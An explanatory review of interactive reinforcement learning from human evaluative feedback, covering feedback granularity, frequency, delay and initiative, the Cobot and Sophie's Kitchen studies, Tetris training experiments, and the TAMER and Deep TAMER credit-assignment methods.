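# How the form, frequency and timing of human feedback affect interactive reinforcement learning

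## How a person teaches an agent by judging its behaviour

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches a machine act and judges its behaviour while it is still learning. The person is called the trainer, and the judgements, such as "good", "bad" or "seven out of ten", are called evaluative feedback. The trainer does not tell the machine the right action, which would be instruction, or perform it, which would be demonstration. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) lists applications including robots that learn to dance and dialogue systems that adapt to their users.

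Teaching by feedback is attractive because people usually find it easier to judge a behaviour than to perform it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who often cannot match the athlete but still gives useful feedback. It also cites an experiment in which agents ended up playing Atari games better than the people who had trained them.

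A trainer can judge an agent's behaviour by pressing one of two buttons or by sliding a mouse along a scale. The trainer can give this feedback after every move or only at the end of an attempt, and can offer it unprompted or when the system requests it. These choices affect how much the agent can learn from each judgement and how much work the trainer must do.

### States, actions and rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no trainer. An agent, which may be a program or a robot, takes an action in some state, then arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, so that it receives more reward over time.

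*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) studies human feedback using a robot arm that has to press a button. Each state combines the position of the robot's gripper with the position of the button. There are 700 states, and in each the robot can move left, right, backward, forward or down by about four to five centimetres. To train the robot without human feedback, the researchers wrote the rewards by hand: +10 for pressing the button, 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards it, −0.4 to −0.5 for a move away, and −1 for going down in the wrong place.

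Each of these rewards rates a single step, but a step also matters for what it leads to. A reinforcement learning agent therefore maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, or return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, only the current reward counts, and when γ is 1, all future rewards count as much as the current one.

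Suppose the gripper is one step to the left of the button and one step behind it, each move toward the button earns 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The shortest route is right, forward, down, and its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.05. If the robot starts by moving left, it loses 0.5 and then needs four more actions (forward, right, right, down), so the return falls to about 7.28.

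Those two returns are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on; in the example, the policy takes a shortest route after the first move. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

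A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state. If the half-trained robot moves right half the time and left half the time, V is 8.17 and the advantage of moving right is 0.88. Later, when the robot moves right nine times out of ten, V rises to 8.87 and the advantage shrinks to 0.18. The action value of moving right is still 9.05, since the move leads to the same place as before.

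### When the reward comes from a person

A hand-written reward function instantly scores every state and action and always returns the same number for the same step, which a person cannot do. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name three obstacles to replacing the reward function with a person: the effort of judging often enough, the time the agent loses while it waits, and the difficulty of giving consistent numbers.

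People judge only a few of an agent's actions, so the designer has to decide how the program should interpret the rest. In one system that Zhang and colleagues describe, a trainer could give +0.5 or −0.5, and the program counted no feedback as 0.

The trainer's judgements also arrive late. Each action in the button study filled a three-second clip. A trainer who watched the same robot live and took two seconds to react would often press "bad" during the robot's next move, even if that move was good. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that the trainer may have meant one state or a whole sequence of states. Deciding which past actions a judgement refers to is called the credit assignment problem, and TAMER, an early and influential system from 2009, addresses it with a calculation.

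People do not always judge the same behaviour the same way, either. Yu and colleagues showed people identical clips twice without telling them, and the ratings often changed. Some of this is inattention or fatigue, but people's standards can also shift. Ji and Chen (2025) argue in *Pref-GUIDE* that trainers often reward an agent early on just for trying, and later expect it to head for the goal. *FRESH* (2020), a method for learning from good/bad labels, formally allows the label for a given state and action to change during training.

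Judging an agent's behaviour also takes time. In the button study, people needed about half an hour to watch and rate ten minutes of video. Ji and Chen call continuous supervision "ultimately unsustainable", and much of the research on interactive reinforcement learning is about getting more out of fewer judgements.

A less obvious difference is in what people mean by a judgement. A reward of 0.5 for moving right covers only that step, whereas a trainer who says "good" has probably already thought ahead to the button. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robot arms, describes this as a general difference between human feedback and ordinary reward. Trainers may also respond to how the agent has been doing, warmly praising a first step in the right direction but giving no praise once the step has become routine. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether human reward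 can replace ordinary reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) ran an early one, in which untrained people taught a simulated robot.

### Five choices

Anyone who builds such a system has to settle five things about the feedback.

- **Value granularity** is how many levels a judgement can take: two for a good/bad button, eleven for a scale from 0 to 10, any value in a range for a slider.
- **Temporal granularity** is how much behaviour one judgement covers: an action, a short clip, or a whole episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish.
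- **Feedback frequency** is the number of judgements per action or per minute.
- **Feedback delay** is the time between a behaviour and the judgement of it.
- **Initiative** is who starts the exchange: the trainer, by volunteering a judgement, or the system, by asking for one.

A designer can change any one of these five choices and leave the rest alone. In the button study, for example, Yu and colleagues varied only the value granularity. They split 90 online workers into two groups of 45 and showed both the same clips, one action at a time. One group clicked good or bad, and the other picked a number from 0 to 10.

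| Choice | The good/bad group in the button study | A change to this choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value granularity | Two levels | Eleven levels, 0 to 10 |
| Temporal granularity | One action | After each action, one verdict on the last five together |
| Frequency | Every action | One action in four |
| Delay | Straight after the clip | The next day, from the same recording |
| Initiative | The web page waits for an answer after each clip | The page never asks, and the trainer presses unprompted after each move |

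In a working system, the choices constrain each other. The hundred different clips in the study came from six attempts at the button, so a trainer giving one score per attempt could have made at most six judgements, where the workers made a hundred. A trainer who decides when to give feedback also decides how often, whatever the designer intended. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer rates the agent by hovering a mouse over a window. This gives continuous feedback, meaning that the rating can take any value in a range and there is a rating at every time step, so the one device fixes both the form and the frequency.

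Kaufmann and colleagues note that judging longer stretches of behaviour gives the person more context but makes credit assignment harder. If a trainer calls a failed attempt "bad", for example, the robot still has to find out which of its moves was the mistake. Judgements of single steps are easy to learn from but tedious to give.

More frequent feedback does not always help an agent learn. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports simulations that separately varied the probability of feedback at each step and its consistency, meaning how reliably it was right. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 did little to increase the reward that the learner collected over 500 episodes. Raising the consistency helped a great deal, and when consistency was poor, extra feedback made the results slightly worse. The feedback in these simulations was advice about what to do, so the findings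 are only suggestive for judgements of what the agent has already done.

What a trainer's silence can mean depends on who can initiate feedback. Silence may indicate agreement if the trainer was free to comment, but it carries no information if the trainer could respond only when asked and the system never asked.

### Two taxonomies of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to classify these choices. It surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions, three of which match choices on the list above. Temporal granularity has the same name and ranges from a single state to the agent's entire behaviour. Value granularity is called "choice set size" and can be binary, discrete or infinite. Initiative is called "engagement", which is proactive when the person volunteers feedback and reactive when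 the system has asked for it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use nearly opposite words because they describe initiative from the machine's side, so the systems in their comparison that send the person queries are "active".

The other six dimensions place evaluative feedback among its neighbours:

- whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe;
- whether the expression is explicit, like a button press, or implicit, like a grimace;
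- whether a judgement stands alone or compares two behaviours;
- whether it concerns a particular piece of behaviour, some feature of it, or the circumstances of the feedback itself;
- whether the person has seen the behaviour or only imagines it;
- whether the feedback is the agent's only source of reward.

Frequency and delay are not among the nine, but Metz and colleagues include response time and latency under "ease", one of seven qualities by which they would measure how good feedback is. Ease also covers mental effort. They expect volunteering feedback to take more effort than answering a query, which is quick, because a person who volunteers feedback must also keep watching for the right moment to give it.

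Kaufmann and colleagues, who started from an earlier version of the same framework, use six attributes. Their "granularity" refers to time, and its levels are steps, segments and episodes. None of the six attributes covers the number of levels in a judgement, frequency, delay or initiative. "Involvement" is whether the person only observes the behaviour or helps to produce it, which is different from initiative. These attributes are probably missing because the survey covers methods in which the agent does not stop for the person and the person need not be present all the time. A late answer does little harm when people judge stored recordings, but in live training it can be attached to the wrong action.

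### The trouble with "scalar feedback"

The phrase "scalar feedback" is common in papers on the subject and has at least three meanings. Ji and Chen use it for TAMER, where they say a judgement is −1, 0 or 1, and for GUIDE, where a judgement can be any value between −1 and 1. Yu and colleagues use it for whole numbers from 0 to 10, as opposed to a good/bad button.

The number of levels and the moment of judgement are more informative than the word "scalar". A zero is neutral on the first two scales and the worst possible mark on the third. "Noisy" scalar feedback also means different things in different papers. Ji and Chen found noise in a mouse position that people adjusted while a game was running, whereas Yu and colleagues found it in numbers that people chose at their own pace after the clip had stopped.

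### What a judgement stands for

The learning algorithm has to treat feedback of any form as some quantity from reinforcement learning, commonly a reward, a value or an advantage. A judgement treated as a reward rates only the present action, and the agent still has to work out what will follow. TAMER treats a judgement as a direct label of the action's value, which already includes the consequences that the trainer foresees, so the agent can pick the action with the highest predicted rating. COACH, a 2017 algorithm, treats a judgement as an advantage, which compares the action with what the agent currently tends to do.

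In the button example, a single "good" for the move to the right would stand for 0.5 on the first reading, 9.05 on the second and 0.88 on the third, and the last figure would drop to 0.18 as the robot improved. Some methods, such as policy shaping, assume less about what a judgement means. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes policy shaping as a method that treats a judgement only as the trainer's opinion on whether the action was the right one, and that can allow for some probability that the trainer is wrong.

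How an algorithm interprets feedback affects its learning. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with computer-generated feedback, convergence on a stable policy depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm was designed for.

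## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: how often people give feedback when free to choose

When people can give feedback at any moment, they decide how often to give it, whereas the experimenter sets the rate of computer-generated feedback. The rates people chose in two early systems were very different. People judged about one in twenty of the actions of Cobot, a program in an online chat community, and they gave feedback less often over time. In Sophie's Kitchen, a video game about a robot learning to bake, players sent about three judgements for every four actions, and their feedback became more frequent.

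### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and act on each other with typed commands called verbs, such as "comfort" or "hug". Cobot had an ordinary user account and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to users, mainly by answering questions about who interacted with whom. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe what happened when they let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions.

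Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic (in four ways), start a "roll call" (in two ways), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users who had not yet interacted. A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in.

Anyone could reward or punish Cobot at any time with two dedicated verbs. Cobot also counted some ordinary verbs of approval and disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) note in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that many users had been directing such verbs at Cobot long before it could learn from them. This implicit feedback therefore took no extra effort, although a playful hug was not always meant as a judgement.

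The program credited any feedback to Cobot's most recent learned action. These actions came about three and a half minutes apart on average, so feedback given half a minute late would usually still go to the right one. But Cobot also answered questions between these actions, so a hug for a good answer counted as a reward for the last learned action, even if that action was to stay silent. Isbell and colleagues treat such misdirected feedback as noise.

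Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 learned actions and received 3,171 feedback events from 254 users. Isbell and colleagues define an event as an action that drew at least one reward or punishment, so about 5% of actions drew any response. Of the 254 users, 218 produced 20 events or fewer and only 15 produced 50 or more. One of them, called User M in the paper, produced 594.

The researchers expected a few people to do most of the training. To keep them from dominating, Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice, because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference, if they had one. User M's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S, another dedicated trainer, produced only 69 events, but these raised the probability of social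 commentary from 11%, its share under random choice, to 38%.

Cobot's average reward per action fell, so by the usual standard the experiment still looked like a failure. The total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell. If users had simply come to dislike Cobot, punishments would have replaced the rewards.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later annoy them. The researchers base this mostly on their own experience in the community and admit that it is hard to quantify. The other is that satisfied users gave less feedback, because once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The evidence is that Users M and S gave feedback less and less often even though Cobot had learned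 their preferences.

Two people are a small sample, and both may simply have grown tired of training. Whatever the cause, falling frequency distorts the estimates of a program that counts silence as zero. Suppose a user gives a reward of 1 to 20 of the first hundred roll calls and to 5 of the next hundred. The average reward for a roll call drops from 0.20 to 0.05, so the program's estimate of its value falls by three quarters, although the user may like roll calls as much as ever. COACH and some other later algorithms allow for feedback that becomes less frequent in this way.

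### Sophie's Kitchen

Feedback to Cobot had declined, so Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, expected it to decline in their experiment too. Their simulated robot, Sophie, had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, transferring the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie could turn left or right and pick up, put down or use an object. The kitchen had about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave Sophie a reward of −1 and sent her back to the start.

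Trainers gave feedback by dragging the mouse up for a positive message, which made a box greener, or down for a negative one, which made it redder. Releasing the button sent Sophie the message as a number between −1 and 1. Sophie did not wait for feedback, and if several messages arrived during one step of the program, only the last one counted. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the action value Q(s, a) from experience. The algorithm used a discount factor of 0.75 and treated the trainer's number as an ordinary reward.

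The 18 participants trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone and paid them between $5 and $10 according to the result. All but one taught Sophie the task.

Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action (standard deviation 0.18). The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were approaching or passing one reward per action. Thomaz and colleagues think that people gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Q-learning can improve without visible signs until the agent starts again after a failure and suddenly does much better. In interviews, many participants described Sophie as learning in such jumps, and some said they had given more rewards after noticing that their feedback helped. This timing was unhelpful because the algorithm benefits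 more from rewards early in training.

A software error interrupted four participants on the first day. Thomaz and colleagues kept these sessions in their analyses of overall reward behaviour but limited some other analyses to the 13 people who completed the whole task. They do not list every analysis that uses the smaller group, but the rise in frequency was probably measured in that group, since dividing a session into quarters requires a complete session.

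#### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so praise for Sophie's improvement does not fully explain the high percentage.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child or a pet, and several said they believed she would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped giving negative feedback because Sophie did not visibly react to it. The researchers planned a new version in which she would respond to it by undoing her last action where possible, for example by putting down an object she had just picked up.

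*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports the same bias in two later experiments, in which university students gave feedback to a Tetris-playing program. Positive feedback outweighed negative in every group. This bias can cause harm when an agent adds up future rewards, because the agent may then collect more praise by delaying than by finishing the task.

#### Rewards for actions not yet taken

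Participants could also click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, so they should have concerned the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of these messages concerned that object.

To find out whether people were trying to steer Sophie, the researchers looked at positive messages about an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf Sophie was facing. She could not have done anything praiseworthy with it yet, so the only sensible interpretation was "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants sent such messages.

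Ordinary reinforcement learning can't credit a reward to an action that hasn't happened yet. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the trainer rewards the bowl, the algorithm credits putting down the spoon. A delay correction would make this worse by crediting an even earlier action.

The object clicks may have encouraged this behaviour, since pointing at a bowl is a natural way to ask for it. The experiment therefore does not establish how often people use a plain good/bad signal to steer an agent. The algorithm also ignored which object participants had clicked on. They gave up on the clicks over time, and many said that the clicks "did not seem to be working". For the next version, Thomaz and colleagues gave guidance its own mouse button. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, reports that an agent designed around trainers' habits learned more quickly.

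### Why feedback fell in one case and rose in the other

| | Cobot | Sophie's Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 254 unpaid users of a chat community | 18 participants, paid by result |
| Length | Five months | One session, which the trainer ended |
| Feedback | About 5 events per 100 actions, from all users together | 77 rewards per 100 actions, from one trainer |
| Trend | Fell | Rose over the first three quarters |
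| Signs of learning | Gradual shifts in a random mixture of actions | Sudden improvements after a restart |

How training ended may explain much of the difference. Sophie's trainers stopped when they thought she had learned enough, so there was no long period afterwards in which their feedback could drop off. Cobot's training had no such end, and Users M and S kept interacting with an agent that already did what they wanted. The two trends could therefore both arise because people give more feedback as they discover that it works and less once there is little left to teach. Neither study followed a trainer closely enough through both stages to confirm this.

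The trainers also had different reasons to take part. Sophie's trainers had agreed to do a task and could earn more by doing it well. Cobot's users had come to LambdaMOO to be with other people, and they must have missed many of Cobot's actions while talking.

Progress was also much harder to see in Cobot. Isbell and colleagues had worried that users would lose interest unless their training had a clear effect, which was another reason to have Cobot learn a separate policy for each person. But Cobot acted only every few minutes, chose its actions at random according to the learned probabilities, and combined each user's preferences with those of everyone else in the room. Even if User S had been alone with Cobot, an increase in social commentary from 11% to 38% of Cobot's actions would have added only about three comments every 40 minutes or so, the time Cobot took to perform eleven actions.

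One of Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments is relevant to the idea that teachers stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. The program used TAMER, so it put each piece where it predicted the trainer's rating would be highest. The researchers told 27 students that they were teaching the program and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of it, but both groups were actually training it. The researchers' main hypothesis was that the teachers would give much less feedback once the program was playing reasonably well, whereas the critics would have no such reason to stop.

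The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses account for the data, favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. Knowing that the agent was learning did not make people stop giving feedback. However, the comparison covered only 720 placements per student, so satisfaction may still matter over months.

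The instructions may matter more. In this experiment, Knox and colleagues told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move. The students responded very often, so in the next experiment the researchers asked them to press only if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the program. The group whose program worked the same way as before gave feedback less often. The students in the two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that how often people choose to give feedback depends partly on how researchers describe the job.

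### Prompting people to give more feedback

If people give less feedback than an agent could use, its designer can try to draw more out of them. Knox and colleagues did this in their second experiment by making the Tetris program play worse when the trainer's attention seemed to slip. After each placement, the program updated two numbers:

a ← 0.2a + f

b ← 0.2b + 1

Here f is 1 if the trainer gave feedback on that placement and 0 if not. The ratio a/b is the recent feedback frequency. If the trainer has been responding to every move, the ratio is 1. It drops to 0.2 after one missed move and to 0.04 after two in a row. As the ratio fell, the program became more likely to choose a placement it predicted the trainer would dislike.

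The experiment had three groups. For 30 students, the program reacted to how often they gave feedback. For another 30, it played badly on a schedule copied from a student in the first group, so the researchers could separate the effect of bad play itself from the effect of its being triggered by a lack of feedback. For the remaining 19, it always chose the move it predicted was best.

Across all the students, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Knox and colleagues then compared only the students who had trained their program to a reasonable standard, since a deliberate mistake is hard to notice in a program that always plays badly. In this subset, the 10 students whose program reacted to them gave feedback more often than the 16 whose program always played as well as it could. This is weak evidence that deliberate mistakes lead people to give more feedback,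 because the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1) and the researchers had chosen the subset by its results.

It did not improve learning. Across all the students, the programs that always played as well as they could learned to clear more lines than those in the other two groups. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves mainly teaches a program to tell poor placements from terrible ones, when it needs to learn to pick the best of several good ones. The misbehaviour may also have frustrated the trainers and made their judgements less accurate.

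#### Showing the trainer a graph

In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tried a gentler method. They also used a Tetris program based on TAMER, but left its choice of moves alone and added a bar graph above the board. They recruited people online and with posters, and let them train the program as much as they liked over seven days. Of 70 recruits, 19 never started or mixed up their login details, which left 51 in three groups:

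- 16 people saw no graph;
- 19 saw how uncertain the program was about each placement;
- 16 saw how many lines the program had cleared in each game.

The uncertainty graph measured how unfamiliar a board was. The program found the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback and calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, d₂ the distance to the next, and d₃ the distance to the third. Distance here means the difference between the boards' features, such as column heights and holes. If all three distances are 10, U is 10. Once the trainer gives feedback on the current board, that board itself becomes the nearest, at distance 0, and U falls to 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.5. The formula does not depend on whether the feedback was positive or negative, so a trainer could shrink the bar by pressing either key.

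Seeing a graph of the program's uncertainty led people to press the feedback keys 390% more than the group that saw no graph, and seeing a graph of its performance led people to press them 165% more. Both differences were statistically significant. Feedback also declined much more slowly in the uncertainty group. Everyone without a graph had stopped training by about 2,800 placements, while some people in the other two groups continued.

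People who saw the performance graph gave more feedback in total than the group without a graph, but they gave it less often. They trained for 565% more placements, and their presses per placement, calculated from the group averages, were about 40% of the no-graph group's rate. People who saw the uncertainty graph trained for 274% more placements than the no-graph group, and the same calculation gives a rate about 30% higher.

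Li and colleagues then tested each trained program on 20 games without further feedback.

| What the trainer saw | Feedback compared with no graph | Average lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | n/a | 926.5 |
| Performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

The group that gave the most feedback had the lowest average score, so giving nearly five times as much feedback had no detectable benefit. Neither graph group's score differed significantly from that of the group without a graph (p = 0.27 for performance and 0.24 for uncertainty), so the experiment does not show that the uncertainty graph harmed learning or that the performance graph helped.

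Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the management maxim "you get what you measure": people who saw the score tried to raise it, and people who saw the uncertainty tried to reduce it, even when they had no useful opinion about a move. To check this, they examined which boards had received feedback. After the first 600 placements, the performance group kept to a fairly narrow range of boards. The uncertainty group judged a much wider range, including many boards with the blocks piled up in the middle, which Li and colleagues thought unlikely to help the program learn. They looked for this explanation only after seeing the scores, but it is supported by the fact that, within the uncertainty group, trainers who concentrated their feedback on a narrower range of boards had better programs.

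## TAMER: matching late feedback to earlier actions

The Tetris programs in the experiments on deliberate mistakes and bar graphs learned with TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). Knox and Stone introduced the method in *TAMER* (2008) for tasks slow enough that a person can judge each action separately. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they extended it to tasks with several actions a second, where the agent has usually taken another action before the trainer can press a key.

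### How the program learns from a key press

TAMER repeats three operations while the agent acts:

1. It works out which recent actions the feedback probably refers to.
2. It adjusts a model of the trainer so that the model's predictions for those actions move closer to the feedback.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The model is a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback this trainer would give for action a in state s. Fitting such a function to examples is ordinary regression, and Knox and Stone used a simple linear version. In Tetris, the program describes a board by 22 numbers, called features, which include the heights of the columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). For each possible placement, the program calculates how much each feature would change, multiplies the change by a weight, and adds up the results to get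 the predicted feedback. After receiving feedback h, it updates each weight w:

w ← w + α(h − Ĥ)x

Here x is the change in the feature, and α is the step size, a small number that limits how much one judgement can alter the model. Suppose a placement adds two holes, the weight for holes is −0.1 and α is 0.05. If we ignore the other features, the predicted feedback is −0.2. If the trainer presses the negative key, worth −1, the error is −0.8 and the weight falls by 0.08, to −0.18. The program now predicts lower feedback for adding holes to any board, including boards the trainer has never seen.

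TAMER ignores future feedback because it assumes that the trainer's judgement of an action already accounts for the action's consequences. It also does not try actions at random, as most reinforcement learning agents need to. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the feedback TAMER predicts for it eventually drops below that for an alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. Knox and Stone point out that this can fail when the trainer does not know about a good action or cannot tell how good it is.

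When the trainer gives no feedback, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. The model's predictions therefore do not fall when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback.

### Dividing a judgement among recent actions

Cobot could credit each judgement to its latest action because its actions came minutes apart. In Tetris, Knox and Stone similarly credited each of the trainer's key presses to the piece that had just landed, since the trainer had time to judge it while the next one fell.

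Neither rule works in mountain car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone's agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that people need at least 200 milliseconds to respond. A key press therefore always came after the relevant action had ended.

They began by assuming that each press refers to one action. The program does not know which action it was, but it knows when each one started and ended. It also has an estimate of how long people take to respond, in the form of a probability density f. The area under f between two delays is the probability that the trainer's delay lies between them. If an action lasted from a to b seconds before the press, the press refers to that action when the delay was between a and b. The probability of this is the action's credit, c:

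c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

For an action still in progress, a is 0. The credits add up to 1 if the program keeps a long enough history of actions.

As an example, let f be uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so every delay in this range is equally likely and no other is possible. The range is 0.6 seconds wide, so an action's credit is the time it spent inside the range divided by 0.6. Suppose the agent has just finished three actions of 0.3 seconds each when the trainer presses a key.

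| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| Newest | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1 s | 1/6 |

A program that ignored the delay would assign all of the feedback to the newest action, even though the trainer is less likely to have meant that action than either of the other two.

The correction matters less when actions are long. If each lasts three seconds, as in the button study, a press one second after an action starts gives that action all the credit. A press half a second after the start splits the credit equally between that action and the one before. But the calculation is accurate only if the density matches the trainer's actual delays. If a trainer takes two seconds to react and presses the key one second into the next action, the formula gives all the credit to that next action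 instead of the one the trainer was judging.

### Turning credits into training labels

The program still has to turn the credits into examples for the regression. Poole and Lee (2021) describe two ways to do this in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*.

The individual method, from the 2009 version of TAMER, makes one label from each judgement. It compares the judgement with the average of the model's predictions for the recent actions, weighted by their credits:

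error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Suppose the trainer in the example pressed the positive key, worth +1, and the model's predictions for the three actions, from oldest to newest, were 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The weighted average is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, so the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The program then adjusts the model to reduce this error, giving the most weight to the features of the middle action.

The aggregate method, which Knox describes in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, makes one label for each action. The label is the sum of all the judgements that might refer to the action, each multiplied by the action's credit for it:

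error = Σ cⱼ hⱼ − Ĥ(s, a)

After a single positive press, the three labels are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the trainer presses the positive key again 0.3 seconds later, after a fourth action, the second action's label rises from 1/2 to 5/6 and the third action's label rises from 1/6 to 2/3.

With aggregate labels, a trainer who has only two keys can express strong approval by pressing repeatedly, because several quick presses can raise a label above 1. Under the individual method, each further press adds another example with the same target of +1. However, some people may press quickly out of habit, which produces the same aggregate labels as enthusiasm.

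### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained the Tetris program, five of them with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the programs were clearing an average of 65.89 lines.

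This was very fast for the time. A reinforcement learning program that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. But the best programs that learned without a trainer eventually did far better. One, which used a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's simple linear model or its way of updating its weights limited how well it could play.

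Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the program further. Feedback per game had risen as the games got longer, up to the third game, then dropped sharply although the games stayed about as long. This fits the suggestion that people give less feedback once they see little left to teach.

In mountain car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 episodes per agent, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. They modeled the feedback delay with a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press came just as an action ended, that action received no credit, the one before it received 1/4, and the two before that received 3/8 each.

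For comparison, Knox and Stone ran two agents that learned without a trainer by Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tuned one to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the agents with human trainers beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and roughly matched it after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

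Knox and Stone's results show that people can train an agent that acts more than six times a second. They did not report mountain car results without the credit calculation, so we can't tell how much correcting for the delay contributed.

### Deep TAMER

A designer has to choose useful features for a linear model, such as the number of holes. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network that could learn from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

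The network had too many parameters to learn from scratch in one training session. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained its first part beforehand, without human feedback, to compress two screen images into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. During the session, they needed the trainer's feedback only to train the smaller second part, which predicted the feedback for each action from these numbers.

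The delay density was uniform between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Since the agent acted about 20 times a second, each judgement applied to about 76 actions, all with equal credit. Deep TAMER used the credits differently from both earlier methods. It treated the judgement as a label for every one of these actions and multiplied each squared error by the action's credit:

loss = c(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

In the three-action example, a positive press would pull all three predictions towards +1, three times as strongly for the middle action as for the newest.

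Because a single press credits 76 actions equally, it gives almost no information about which action was good. The network has to learn from many presses which situations and actions regularly come before praise. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 actions, so a typical action fell within the range of about three signals.

Warnell and colleagues also made the program reuse old feedback. It updated the network as soon as new feedback came in, and stored each judgement with the actions it might refer to. After every tenth action, it also updated the network on a random sample from this store. In 100 actions, the network typically had about four updates from new feedback and ten from the store, so the program got more updates from the same amount of feedback.

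Reusing old feedback can be a problem if the trainer's standards change. Knox and Stone had recommended learning methods that can follow such changes, but Deep TAMER kept all feedback for the whole session and learned from both early and late judgements. If a trainer praised a clumsy throw in the second minute but would have punished it in the twelfth, the program would keep learning from the praise. This may not matter much in a 15-minute session.

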